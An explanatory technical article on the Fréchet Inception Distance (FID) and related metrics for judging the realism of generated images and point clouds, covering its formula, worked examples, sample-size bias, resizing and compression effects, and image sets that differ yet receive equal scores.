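# Fréchet distances (FID and FRD) as measures of realism for generated images and point clouds

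## What a Fréchet distance between two sets of images measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) scores an image generator by comparing a set of its images with a set of real ones. The score is a single number, which is zero when the two sets agree in everything the score takes into account and larger the more they differ. People therefore read a lower FID as the sign of a better generator. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, a paper mostly about training generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks, one producing images and the other learning to tell them from real data. They used the score to show that their training method gave better images than the usual one. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), who propose an alternative in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, still call FID arguably the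 most widely used metric of its kind.

The Fréchet distance used in FID can also compare other kinds of data. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) lists versions for video, audio and protein structures, and the Fréchet Range Distance (FRD) is a version for LiDAR scans, the point clouds that a laser scanner records. Each version uses its own neural network to turn samples into lists of numbers, but they all compare those lists with the same formula.

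### A generator's output as a set

An image generator turns random numbers into pictures. A GAN does this in one pass through a network, while a diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Many generators of both kinds also take a text prompt or a category. New random numbers produce a new picture, so a generator is a probability distribution over images, which is how *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection* (2026) defines it. Any batch of its pictures is a sample from that distribution.

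Generated images are hard to score individually because they have no original to compare against. The error in a compressed photograph can be measured pixel by pixel against the original, but no training photograph is the correct version of a generated face, and a face that matched one exactly would be a copy. An evaluator can instead compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, checking whether glasses appear about as often, whether the lighting varies as much, and whether hats and outdoor backgrounds appear together as often.

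According to Heusel and colleagues, a generative model should produce data that matches the observed data. Any distance between the probability distributions of the generated and observed data could therefore serve as a score in principle, but nobody can write either distribution down. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, and even a million such images leave almost all of the space of possible images empty.

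An earlier measure, the Inception Score, avoided the problem by not comparing generated images with real ones. It runs the generated images through a classifier and gives a high score when each image gets a confident label and the labels vary across the set. A generator could therefore score well by producing crisp, varied objects that looked nothing like the training data. Heusel and colleagues kept the classifier but added a comparison with real images.

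### Features, mean and covariance

The classifier is Inception-v3, a neural network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. To label an image, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. A trained network used for its activations instead of its final answer is called a feature network. The activations for one image form its feature vector, and the space of these vectors is the feature space.

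Images are mapped into a feature space because distances there are meant to reflect how similar the images look. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value, though a viewer sees the same picture. In a good feature space the two versions would lie close together. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that FID relies on an implicit assumption that its feature space has this kind of general perceptual relevance, and they give several reasons to doubt it.

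Once every image is a point, a set of images is a cloud of points, and FID describes each cloud by its mean and covariance. The mean is the cloud's centre, the average value of each feature over the set. The covariance describes the cloud's width and shape. It includes the variance of each feature, which is the average squared deviation from the mean; its square root is the standard deviation, or spread. For each pair of features, it also includes the average product of their deviations, which is positive when the features tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and near zero when they have no linear relation.

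Suppose one feature responded to water and another to boats, though Inception's features rarely have such clear meanings. A generator might match the real photographs in how often water appears and how often boats appear, but put half the boats on lawns. The mean and variance of each feature would then be right, and only the covariance between the two features would be wrong.

FID uses 2,048 features, so the mean is a list of 2,048 numbers. The covariance is a 2,048-by-2,048 table with the variances on its diagonal, and it has about 2.1 million distinct entries.

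FID compares only means and covariances. Heusel and colleagues start from the fact that two distributions are the same, for all practical purposes, when they give the same average for every function in a rich enough family. Polynomials are a natural family to try. First-degree polynomials give the means, second-degree polynomials give the covariances, and higher degrees describe properties such as lopsidedness and heavy tails. Heusel and colleagues kept only the first two degrees "for practical reasons", presumably because a table of third-degree averages for 2,048 features would have some 1.4 billion distinct entries.

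A mean and a covariance do not determine a distribution, so FID assumes a Gaussian. In many dimensions, this bell curve becomes an ellipsoidal cloud centred on the mean, with its widths and tilt set by the covariance. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further information. Image sets with the same mean and covariance receive the same score, even if they differ in other ways.

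### The computation

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a reference set, the real images to compare against. Heusel and colleagues used the whole training set.
2. Generate a large number of images, by convention 50,000.
3. Pass every image of both sets through Inception-v3 and stop just before the classification layer. At that depth the network has produced 2,048 feature maps, each a grid of 8 by 8 activations. Average each map over its 64 positions. Every image is now a vector of 2,048 numbers.
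4. Compute the mean μr and covariance Σr of the real vectors, and the mean μg and covariance Σg of the generated ones.
5. Treat each pair as a Gaussian and compute the distance between the two:

FID = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The averaging in the third step discards position, so a strong activation in the top left corner of a map gives the same average as an equally strong one at the bottom right. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues contrast this with feature spaces known to track human perception, which keep the positions and have around six million dimensions. No realistic number of images would be enough to estimate a covariance matrix of that size, which is partly why the feature space is small.

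The first term of the formula, ||μr − μg||², is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. It equals the sum of the squared differences between them across the 2,048 features.

The second term compares the shapes of the clouds. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of a table, so Tr(Σr) is the total variance of the real features and Tr(Σg) that of the generated ones. The formula adds these and subtracts twice the trace of (ΣrΣg)^½, a matrix square root, meaning the table that gives ΣrΣg when multiplied by itself. For given total variances, the trace of this root is largest when the clouds stretch in the same directions in the same proportions. If the two covariances are equal, the product is Σr times itself and its root is Σr, so the bracket is Σr + Σr − 2Σr, or zero. If they differ, the term is positive. Some papers, including Lee and Kim, write the root as (Σr^½ΣgΣr^½)^½,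 a different matrix with the same trace, so the distance does not change.

The formula in the 2017 paper gives the square of a distance, and people quote this squared value as FID. Doubling a shift between the means therefore quadruples its contribution, and a fall in FID from 20 to 5 means that the underlying distance has halved.

The distance also depends on the feature space, so values from different feature networks are not comparable. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same face generator, a GAN called StyleGAN2, at 5.30 with Inception-v3, 2.76 with CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions) and 1.42 with SwAV (a network trained without labels).

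A single image does not have an FID. To find out which parts of one image mattered for the score, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first had to compute the statistics of 49,999 other generated images and then add that image.

### Two worked examples

Imagine a feature network that gives just one number per image. The covariance table shrinks to a single variance, the trace has nothing to add up, and the second term becomes σr² + σg² − 2σrσg, which is (σr − σg)². The whole formula is then

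(μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated images have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the distance is (0 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. Half of it comes from the difference in means and half from the generated images' smaller standard deviation.

That value of 2 is the smallest average squared shift that can turn one fitted Gaussian into the other, an interpretation Lee and Kim use to analyze FID. Here the rearrangement that achieves this minimum sends each real value x to 1 + x/2. A real value of 2 stays where it is, a value of 0 moves by 1, and a value of −2 moves by 2. Averaging the squared shifts over the real distribution gives 2 again.

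The second example uses two features, each with a variance of 1 and the same mean in both sets. The correlation between them is 0 in the real set but 0.8 in the generated set, as if boats appeared with water far more reliably than they should. Someone who checked one feature at a time would find no difference.

The formula does give a nonzero distance. The first term is zero, and the variances add up to Tr(Σr + Σg) = 4. Because Σr is the identity matrix, (ΣrΣg)^½ is the square root of Σg. The generated cloud has variance 1.8 along the diagonal on which both features rise together, and 0.2 at right angles to it. The square roots of these variances are about 1.342 and 0.447, which sum to 1.789, so the distance is 4 − 2 × 1.789, or about 0.42.

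One can check this by treating each diagonal as a one-dimensional problem with spread 1 on the real side: (1 − 1.342)² + (1 − 0.447)² = 0.117 + 0.306. Most of the distance comes from squeezing the round cloud along one diagonal, and the rest from stretching it along the other. Halving the correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the distance to about 0.08, a fifth as much, so the distance is far from proportional to the correlation.

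Real comparisons mix both kinds of difference. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from 2,048 perpendicular directions in feature space, which add up exactly to the total. They applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, with the captioned photographs of the COCO dataset as reference. The FID was 14.6. A single direction accounted for 24% of it, and the clouds had different centres along that direction because the generated images tended to be simple pictures of one subject, while COCO has cluttered scenes. The next direction accounted for 3.8%. The centres coincided there, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the real variance, with a narrower range of lighting and of indoor and outdoor settings. Along the third direction, which was related to food, they had 1.16 times the real variance. The total FID doesn't show which of these differences contributed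 to it.

### Where the name comes from

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces FID's name to a 1957 paper in which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet asked how far apart two probability distributions are. Anyone who looks up "Fréchet distance" is likely to find a different quantity first, the distance between two curves that Fréchet defined in his 1906 doctoral thesis. It is usually illustrated by a person walking a dog, each following a separate path. Each may change speed but neither may turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

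Fréchet started from an idea of his friend Paul Lévy. Suppose each trial produces two random numbers, X following the first distribution and Y following the second. The distributions determine how X and Y behave separately, but not how they are paired. Large values of X might occur with large values of Y, with small ones, or with no pattern at all. Each way of pairing them gives an average value of (X − Y)², and the squared distance between the distributions is the lowest average that pairings can reach or approach.

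Fréchet then worked out what that average is. In the notation used for FID it equals

(μr − μg)² + σr² + σg² − 2rσrσg

where r is the correlation between X and Y. The means and spreads are fixed in advance, so only r depends on the pairing, and the best pairing is the one that makes r as large as possible. Two Gaussians can reach r = 1, which turns the expression into the one-dimensional formula above. In the first worked example, pairing large values with large ones gives 2, pairing at random gives 6, and pairing large values with small ones gives 10. As Fréchet noted, the short formula also holds for two uniform distributions, or for any two that have the same shape up to shifting and stretching.

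A quarter of a century later, Dowson and Landau (1982) went from one dimension to many in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*. They derived the closed form with the trace and the matrix square root, which Heusel and colleagues later applied to Inception features. They also showed that the covariance part alone yields a natural distance between covariance matrices. The formula is still useful when the distributions are not Gaussian. Wu reports a 1990 result by Gelbrich that the value computed from the means and covariances of any two distributions never exceeds their true squared distance. FID is therefore a lower bound on the squared distance between the two clouds of features. It is exact when the clouds share an elliptical shape, but can otherwise be much too low.

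The Fréchet distance between two curves can be zero when the distance between the corresponding distributions is not, as an example from Wu shows. Take numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then take their square roots, which crowd towards 1. Arranged in increasing order, each collection traces a path from 0 to 1. A walker on one path and a dog on the other can adjust their pace to stay side by side throughout, so the distance between the curves is zero. The two distributions are different, though, and the square of Fréchet's 1957 distance between them is 1/30. The paths differ only in pace, which the distance between curves ignores but the distance between distributions takes into account, because the pace reflects how much of the data lies where.

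Mathematicians now mostly call the 1957 quantity the 2-Wasserstein distance, and papers on FID use both names. The newer name gives no fairer credit than the old one. Wu quotes the mathematician Ludger Rüschendorf as saying that a historically correct name might have to include Gini, Dall'Aglio, Kantorovich, Vasershtein and Mallows.

### Fidelity, diversity and MMD

A generator can fall short in fidelity, which is how closely its individual samples resemble real ones, or in diversity, which is how much of the variety of the real data they cover. A model that repeatedly produces one flawless face has high fidelity but almost no diversity. If a model covers every kind of face but blurs a third of them, its diversity is high and its fidelity suffers.

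FID responds to both faults but does not distinguish between them. Suppose, in the one-dimensional formula, that the real data have spread 2 and two generators have the correct mean, one with spread 1 and the other with spread 3. The first misses the outer reaches of the real data and the second produces values well beyond them, but both score exactly 1. Vashist and colleagues attribute the problem to symmetry: the distance is the same in both directions, so its size cannot show which set contains something the other lacks. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) made the same complaint about FID six years earlier, and *CADMA* (2026) repeats that when one model beats another on FID, it is unclear whether fidelity, diversity or both made the difference.

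The obvious remedy is to report two numbers, precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the region of the real data, and recall is the share of real samples that fall within the region of the generated data. The common version defines each region by drawing a ball around every sample, large enough to reach one of its nearest neighbours in the same set. Naeem and colleagues found that precision and recall did not indicate a match when the two distributions were identical, and that outliers distorted the scores. They proposed density and coverage as replacements.

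FID's inability to separate poor fidelity from poor diversity is a real defect, but metrics that score the two separately are not necessarily more trustworthy. *Position* (2025) reports that every available fidelity and diversity metric it tested failed many simple sanity checks. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs until the damage was obvious. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 throughout, because the balls were so large that the degraded images still fell inside them. Their own proposal drops the balls and measures the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and from each real image to the nearest generated one.

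A separate group of alternatives to FID avoids the Gaussian assumption by using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples. The squared MMD is the average similarity of feature vectors within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. MMD needs a rule for rating the similarity of two vectors but assumes nothing about how the vectors in either set are distributed. Two of FID's best-known rivals, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) and CMMD, are based on it.

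## The 2017 tests of FID, and how sample size and resizing change the score

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs. A score that measures how far a set of images is from real ones should rise as the damage gets worse. They used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits, and took the mean and covariance of the whole collection as the reference. For each test they drew 50,000 portraits at random, damaged them and computed the FID.

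### Six kinds of damage

They tried six kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity:

- Gaussian noise: they blended each portrait with random pixel values, which made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the result.
- Blur: they smoothed each portrait with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 1, 2 or 4 pixels.
- Black rectangles: they covered parts of each portrait with five rectangles at random places, in three sizes.
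- Swirl: they twisted the middle of each portrait into a spiral.
- Salt-and-pepper noise: they turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white.
- Foreign images: they replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the portraits with ImageNet photographs of all 1,000 categories.

FID rose with every increase in severity for all six kinds of damage. Heusel and colleagues subtracted the Inception Score from its maximum so that it should also rise with the damage, but the resulting value fluctuated, stayed flat or fell.

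The classifier was trained to label ImageNet photographs, so mixing them into a set of portraits can improve the Inception Score even as the set becomes less like CelebA. In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) likewise found that the Inception Score did not penalize natural images from an unrelated source at all.

Part of the original contrast may have been due to how the experiment was set up. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) repeated it in *Demystifying MMD GANs* with a small change. They damaged the 160,000 training portraits and compared them with 20,000 held-out ones. The Inception Score tracked severity for more of the six kinds of damage than it had in the original experiment.

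The same paper has stronger evidence against the Inception Score, from eight GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms. Real bedroom photographs not used in training got an Inception Score of 2.36, worse than all eight GANs, which scored from 2.40 to 3.46. The real photographs had a far better FID, at 2.49 against 31.95 for the best GAN and 292.77 for the worst. The GAN with the highest Inception Score had an FID of 122.03.

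### The case for FID

Xu and colleagues tested several metrics on portraits and bedrooms, using only 2,000 images per set. They computed the Fréchet distance on features from the classifier ResNet-34 instead of Inception, and reported that Inception features gave very similar results. The distance rose as they mixed more generated images into a real set, and when they simulated a loss of diversity by removing whole clusters of similar photographs or replacing each photograph in a cluster with the cluster's centre. The Inception Score barely reacted to the removed clusters. The Fréchet distance hardly changed when they shifted photographs by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees, which a viewer would consider harmless.

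Computing the distance took about eight seconds on a single graphics card, mostly to extract the features. This was fast enough to track a generator during training. Heusel and colleagues computed the FID after every 1,000 updates of one GAN, and reported that their training method lowered the GAN's best FID on CelebA from 21.4 to 12.5. Xu and colleagues considered the Fréchet distance a good metric but preferred MMD and a nearest-neighbour test.

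The evidence that FID agrees with people was weaker. Heusel and colleagues wrote that FID was consistent with human judgement, and supported this with sheets of generated faces at FIDs of 500, 300, 133, 100, 45, 13 and 3. The faces visibly improve as FID falls, but the steps are large and no panel of raters took part. Two large comparisons of GANs, *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) and *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018), repeated the claim and cited Heusel and colleagues for it.

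*HYPE* (2019), a benchmark based on people's judgements of generated images, found almost no rank correlation between its human scores and FID on two sets of faces (−0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement). KID did better at −0.609, but neither result was statistically significant. The significance levels correspond to just six generators, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The early studies therefore support using FID to detect large differences in quality, but leave open whether it can rank generators of similar quality.

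*Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (Radoynova, Pantze and colleagues, 2026) used FID for a coarse comparison, the kind where it works best. The team wanted artificial photographs of a laboratory test in which a virus leaves visible holes in a layer of stained cells, so they rebuilt one real photograph in 3D software at three grades of realism. The FID was 122.80 for the most realistic version, 148.53 for the middle one and 166.65 for the least realistic. The middle version scored marginally better than the most realistic one on simple pixel-by-pixel error.

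Those three values were computed from only six patches cut from each image, far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, and the researchers assigned the grades of realism themselves. The order was the same with 1,000 rendered images per grade, which gave FIDs of 103.27, 145.50 and 191.64. But when Radoynova and colleagues trained a network to find the dishes' wells in real photographs, the least realistic images made better training data than the middle grade, despite their higher FID.

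Their sets of 100 images had FIDs of 107.74, 146.95 and 196.53, slightly higher at every grade than those of the sets of 1,000. Small samples tend to raise the FID.

### Why a finite sample inflates the score

A perfect generator, whose images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones, has a true FID of zero. Its measured FID is higher because the mean and covariance of a finite batch are slightly off. The distance cannot fall below zero, so these chance errors can only raise the score. The estimate is therefore biased upward, meaning that its average over many repetitions is higher than the true value.

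The size of the bias is easy to derive in a simplified case where the d features are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1, so the true covariance is the identity matrix I. We also assume that the reference mean and covariance are exact, so only the N generated images introduce errors.

The average of N independent values with variance 1 has variance 1/N, so the squared error in each feature's mean is 1/N on average. Summing over d features gives an average of d/N for the first term of the FID formula, which compares the means.

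The measured covariance table is I + E, where E holds the errors. Its eigenvalues are the variances of the measured cloud along the cloud's own perpendicular axes. Since the true variance is 1 in every direction, an eigenvalue λ adds (√λ − 1)² to the FID, just as in the one-dimensional formula. If λ = 1 + ε and ε is small, √λ is about 1 + ε/2, so the contribution is about ε²/4. The sum of all the ε² equals the sum of the squared entries of E, so the second term of FID is about a quarter of that sum.

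It remains to find how large the entries of E are. An off-diagonal entry is the error in the average product of two independent features, and its square is 1/N on average. A diagonal entry is the error in a variance, and its square is 2/N on average. There are d(d − 1) entries off the diagonal and d on it, so the squares add up to d(d − 1)/N + 2d/N = d(d + 1)/N. Dividing by four and adding the part from the means gives

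expected FID of a perfect generator ≈ d/N + d(d + 1)/(4N)

With d = 2,048 and N = 50,000, a perfect generator would score about 21, with 0.04 coming from the means and 20.98 from the covariance. The covariance contributes so much because its roughly 2.1 million distinct entries are estimated from only 50,000 images. With 10,000 images, the expected score would be about 105. If the reference statistics also came from a sample of N images, the bias would roughly double.

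Real Inception features have unequal and mostly smaller variances, so the actual bias differs. If all the variances shrink by the same factor, so does the bias, and a variance of 0.1 per feature would reduce the 21 to 2.1. The features are also not Gaussian. As Bińkowski and colleagues point out, they are never negative, and about 2% of them are exactly zero. The 21 illustrates how the bias arises, but it isn't a correction to subtract from published scores. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) measured a total FID of only 4.33 for the face generator StyleGAN at 50,000 images, so subtracting 21 would give a negative score.

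The bias remains substantial on real photographs. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Both sets contain the same kind of picture, so the FID should be close to zero, but at 10,000 images it was about 8.1 and still falling as the sample grew.

### When the bias reverses a ranking

The bias raises some generators' scores more than others', so it can change their ranking even when evaluators use the same sample size for all of them.

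Bińkowski and colleagues show this with a single feature. The real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One generator matches this distribution exactly, while another has a standard deviation of 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of samples. For m = 100, the true distances are 0 for the exact generator and 0.0001 for the narrower one, but the narrower generator has the lower expected score, 0.0149 against 0.0150. Sample statistics vary less for a narrower distribution, and here that outweighs the small error in spread, so the bias favours a slight lack of diversity.

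They also built a case closer to real use, with 2,048 features and distributions shaped somewhat like those of Inception features. Distribution A had a true distance of 1123.0 from the reference and distribution B 1114.8, so B was closer. At 50,000 samples the average scores were 1133.7 for A and 1136.2 for B, and A wrongly appeared closer in all 100 repetitions. Those scores varied by only a few tenths of a point between repetitions, so repeating the measurement would have made someone more confident in the wrong answer. At 100,000 samples the averages were 1128.0 for A and 1126.4 for B, and the order was right every time.

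Chong and Forsyth observed the same problem in trained generators. They independently trained two GANs of identical design on CelebA, and which one had the lower FID depended on the sample size. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by FID at any fixed number of images. This warning matters for generators with close scores, but it is too strict for large gaps. The bedroom GANs with FIDs of 31.95 and 292.77, for example, would be unlikely to swap ranks with more images.

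### Extrapolation and KID

Chong and Forsyth's remedy uses the fact that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, apart from much smaller terms. A plot of FID against 1/N is therefore nearly a straight line:

FID at N images ≈ FID at infinitely many images + K/N

The slope K differs between generators, so their rankings can flip as the number of images, N, changes. To estimate the FID for infinitely many images, the method generates 50,000 images and computes the FID of 15 subsets, ranging from 5,000 images to all 50,000. It then fits a straight line to these scores against 1/N and takes the line's value at 1/N = 0. As a check, the same method was used to predict the FID at 100,000 images, and the predictions accurately matched the FID measured directly.

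The method would have corrected the ranking of distributions A and B, putting B ahead. With two sample sizes, one twice the other, the extrapolated value is twice the score at the larger size minus the score at the smaller. For A this gives 2 × 1128.0 − 1133.7 = 1122.3, and for B it gives 2 × 1126.4 − 1136.2 = 1116.6. Both are within two points of the true distances.

Chong and Forsyth also replaced the generator's random input numbers with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly than random sampling does. This made the scores slightly steadier: for StyleGAN, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.041 to 0.035. Neither this nor the extrapolation corrects errors in the reference statistics, because their method treats the real images as fixed. The extrapolated score is the distance to one particular reference set, which may be a small sample of the real data.

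Extrapolation leaves a small bias, and no estimator of FID can be unbiased in every case. Bińkowski and colleagues proved this using a mixture that takes a share α of its samples from one distribution and the rest from another. The average value of any estimator computed from n samples is a polynomial in α of degree at most n, since each draw contributes one factor of α or 1 − α. But the mixture's true FID involves its standard deviation, the square root of a quadratic in α, which is not a polynomial, so the two cannot agree for every α.

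Their alternative was to change the distance. KID is the squared MMD between Inception features, with the similarity of two feature vectors x and y defined as

(x·y/d + 1)³

Here x·y is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of x and y. Because of the third power, KID compares lopsidedness as well as means and covariances. Its estimate is unbiased because it leaves out each vector's pairing with itself when averaging the similarities within a set. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was essentially zero at 2,000 images, while FID was still large. CMMD also needs far fewer images than FID.

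The computation needed for KID grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged it over small batches, using 100 batches of 1,000 images in their experiments. KID and FID ranked their eight GANs for bedroom images in the same order. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* therefore used FID rather than KID, on the expectation that the rankings would match. KID is safer for small samples or close scores, but it depends on the same Inception features as FID and on how the images are processed before they reach the network.

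### Resizing

Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so any program that computes FID must first resize the images. Shrinking an image by dropping pixels produces false patterns, called aliasing. Fine stripes can turn into broad bands, and smooth edges become jagged. The standard way to prevent this is to blur the image before shrinking it, using more blur the more it shrinks.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that common FID programs did not do this. PIL, a widely used image library, adjusts the blur to the amount of shrinking, but the functions in the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of FID used a filter of fixed width, whatever the size of the original.

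They measured the effect on FFHQ, a set of portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and on faces generated by StyleGAN2. The table gives the FID for each resizing method in three comparisons. In the first two, they resized the real reference images with PIL's bicubic method and the other set with the listed method. In the last, they used the listed method for both sets.

| Resizing method | Real images against the same real images | StyleGAN2 against real images | StyleGAN2 against real images, same method for both |
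|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Dropping pixels | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

When PIL's bicubic method resized both sets, the FID between the generated and real faces was 2.98. The FID between two copies of the real photographs was 4.36 when PyTorch resized one copy and PIL the other. Such a mismatch can easily happen, for instance when one group publishes the statistics of its reference images and another resizes its generated images with different software.

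Using the same resizing method for both sets of images removes the mismatch, but the choice of method still affects the score. Cruder resizing gave lower scores, and dropping pixels gave the lowest. The gap was wider for paintings of faces, which scored 65.32 with PIL bicubic and 55.09 with dropped pixels. Parmar and colleagues infer that careful resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between the two sets. A lower score from a cruder method therefore doesn't mean the images are better.

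Resizing also affects training, because researchers often shrink a dataset first to save computation. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on versions of FFHQ shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels in different ways, then scored every model with the same careful procedure. The model trained on properly blurred images scored worse, with an FID of 6.21, than the one trained on images with dropped pixels, which had an FID of 4.82. They attribute this to properly shrunk photographs keeping more of the original detail, which makes them harder to imitate.

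These shifts mattered because recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by no more than one point of FID at the time. When Parmar and colleagues compared several training methods, and several checkpoints of a model that turns horses into zebras, the choice of resizing function could change which method or checkpoint scored best.

### Compression

JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice, while PNG keeps every pixel value. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ portraits of 256 by 256 pixels as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default setting, and compared them with the PNG originals. The two versions looked the same, but the FID between them was about 21, compared with around 3 for faces generated by StyleGAN2. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which both formats require, changed the score by less than 0.01.

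Compression can also improve a score. The church photographs in LSUN, another standard collection, came as JPEGs of quality 75. A StyleGAN2 trained on them reached an FID of 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues saved its output without loss. Saving the same output as JPEGs of quality 87 lowered the FID by 13%, to 3.48. The generator had only partly learned to reproduce the compression artifacts in its training data, and saving its output as JPEGs added some of the missing artifacts.

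### What a comparable FID needs

Two FID values are comparable only if four things match.

FID depends on the number of real and generated images used to compute it. Chong and Forsyth note that some papers used 50,000 generated images and others 10,000, and using fewer images raises the score even when the generator is the same.

The reference set must also be the same, including whether it contains training or held-out images. Heusel and colleagues used training images, but Bińkowski and colleagues used held-out test images for CIFAR-10. *Are GANs Created Equal?* points out that a "memory GAN" that stored the training images would get a perfect score. Held-out images make such copying easier to detect.

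The feature network must be the same down to its weights.

The image processing covers the resolution, resizing method and file format, both when preparing the training data and when computing the score. Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that fixes the resizing step and includes precomputed statistics for common datasets. They also recommend storing training images as PNG files.

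Matching all four does not make the bias equal for two generators. If their scores differ by a point or less, it is worth extrapolating both scores to infinitely many images, or also computing KID, before calling one generator better.

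## Different image sets that receive the same score

Two sets of images can have the same FID and look nothing alike, even when an evaluator has matched the sample size, reference set, feature network and image processing. Vashist and colleagues base much of their case against FID on such pairs. Some pairs differ only in ways that the mean and covariance don't capture. In others, one generator produces too little variety and the other produces bad samples, and both faults raise FID to the same value.

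### Sets with equal means and covariances

One example compares a standard Gaussian with a distribution that is uniform between −√3 and √3 in every coordinate. Both have mean 0. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12, so a width of 2√3 gives a variance of 1, which matches the Gaussian. The coordinates are independent in both cases, so both covariance matrices are the identity and the Fréchet distance is zero.

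With 2,048 features, the two clouds would barely overlap. A Gaussian coordinate falls outside the uniform distribution's range of ±√3 about 8.3% of the time, so a typical Gaussian vector has about 170 coordinates outside that range. The chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁷⁷.

The paper's other example has eleven points in a plane. The reference set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The second set is the centre point plus the corners of the same pentagon turned by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of √5/2. Both sets have their mean at the centre. The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 2.5 in the first set and 3.125 in the second. The usual sample variance divides these sums by the number of points minus one, giving 2.5/4 and 3.125/5, which are both 0.625. The vertical variances are also 0.625 and the coordinates are uncorrelated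 in both sets, so the distance is again zero.

Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for every distribution with any spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, and therefore the same score. If the original isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, a set of isolated points works. Each point lies one standard deviation from the mean along every principal axis of the cloud, either forwards or backwards, with the direction along each axis chosen at random.

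Chen also started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while real photographs held out from the reference set scored 58.6. The small sample inflated the latter score. KID was close to zero for both sets, so it did not distinguish the noise from the photographs either.

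The noise images had an unfair advantage because Chen fitted them to the same photographs later used to score them. Another of Chen's tests removed this advantage by drawing fresh samples from a two-humped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of CIFAR-10. The FID was 24.5 at 2,000 samples and 2.00 at 25,000, while real features scored 24.3 and 1.99 against other real features, so collecting more samples would not have revealed that the distributions differed.

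### Opposite faults with equal scores

In the earlier one-dimensional example, generators of spread 1 and spread 3 both scored 1 against real data of spread 2. If all three distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, about 4.6% of real values lie more than 4 from the mean. The narrow generator almost never produces such values (about six times in 100,000), while the wide one produces them 18% of the time, four times as often as they occur in the real data.

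In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, with similar FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic images of only some of the ten digits, while the other produced poor images that seemed to include all ten. They found the same effect with real photographs. When the reference set contained five CIFAR-10 categories, a set missing one of them had about the same FID as a set with a sixth category added.

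Diffusion models have a setting called guidance, which pushes each image closer to its requested category. Stronger guidance makes images cleaner but more alike. Chen varied the guidance on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and FID was lowest at 2. It was higher at 1, where many samples were poor, and at 4 and 8, where variety collapsed. A user who saw only the higher FID could not tell whether to raise or lower the guidance.

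A generator can also get a good FID despite producing too little variety if the real images vary little. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, scored BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, one category at a time. Its images of lemons and broccoli lacked much of the real variation, but its FID for both categories was good. This follows from the one-dimensional formula, in which a generator with half the real spread scores 1 if the real spread is 2, but only 0.01 if the real spread is 0.2.

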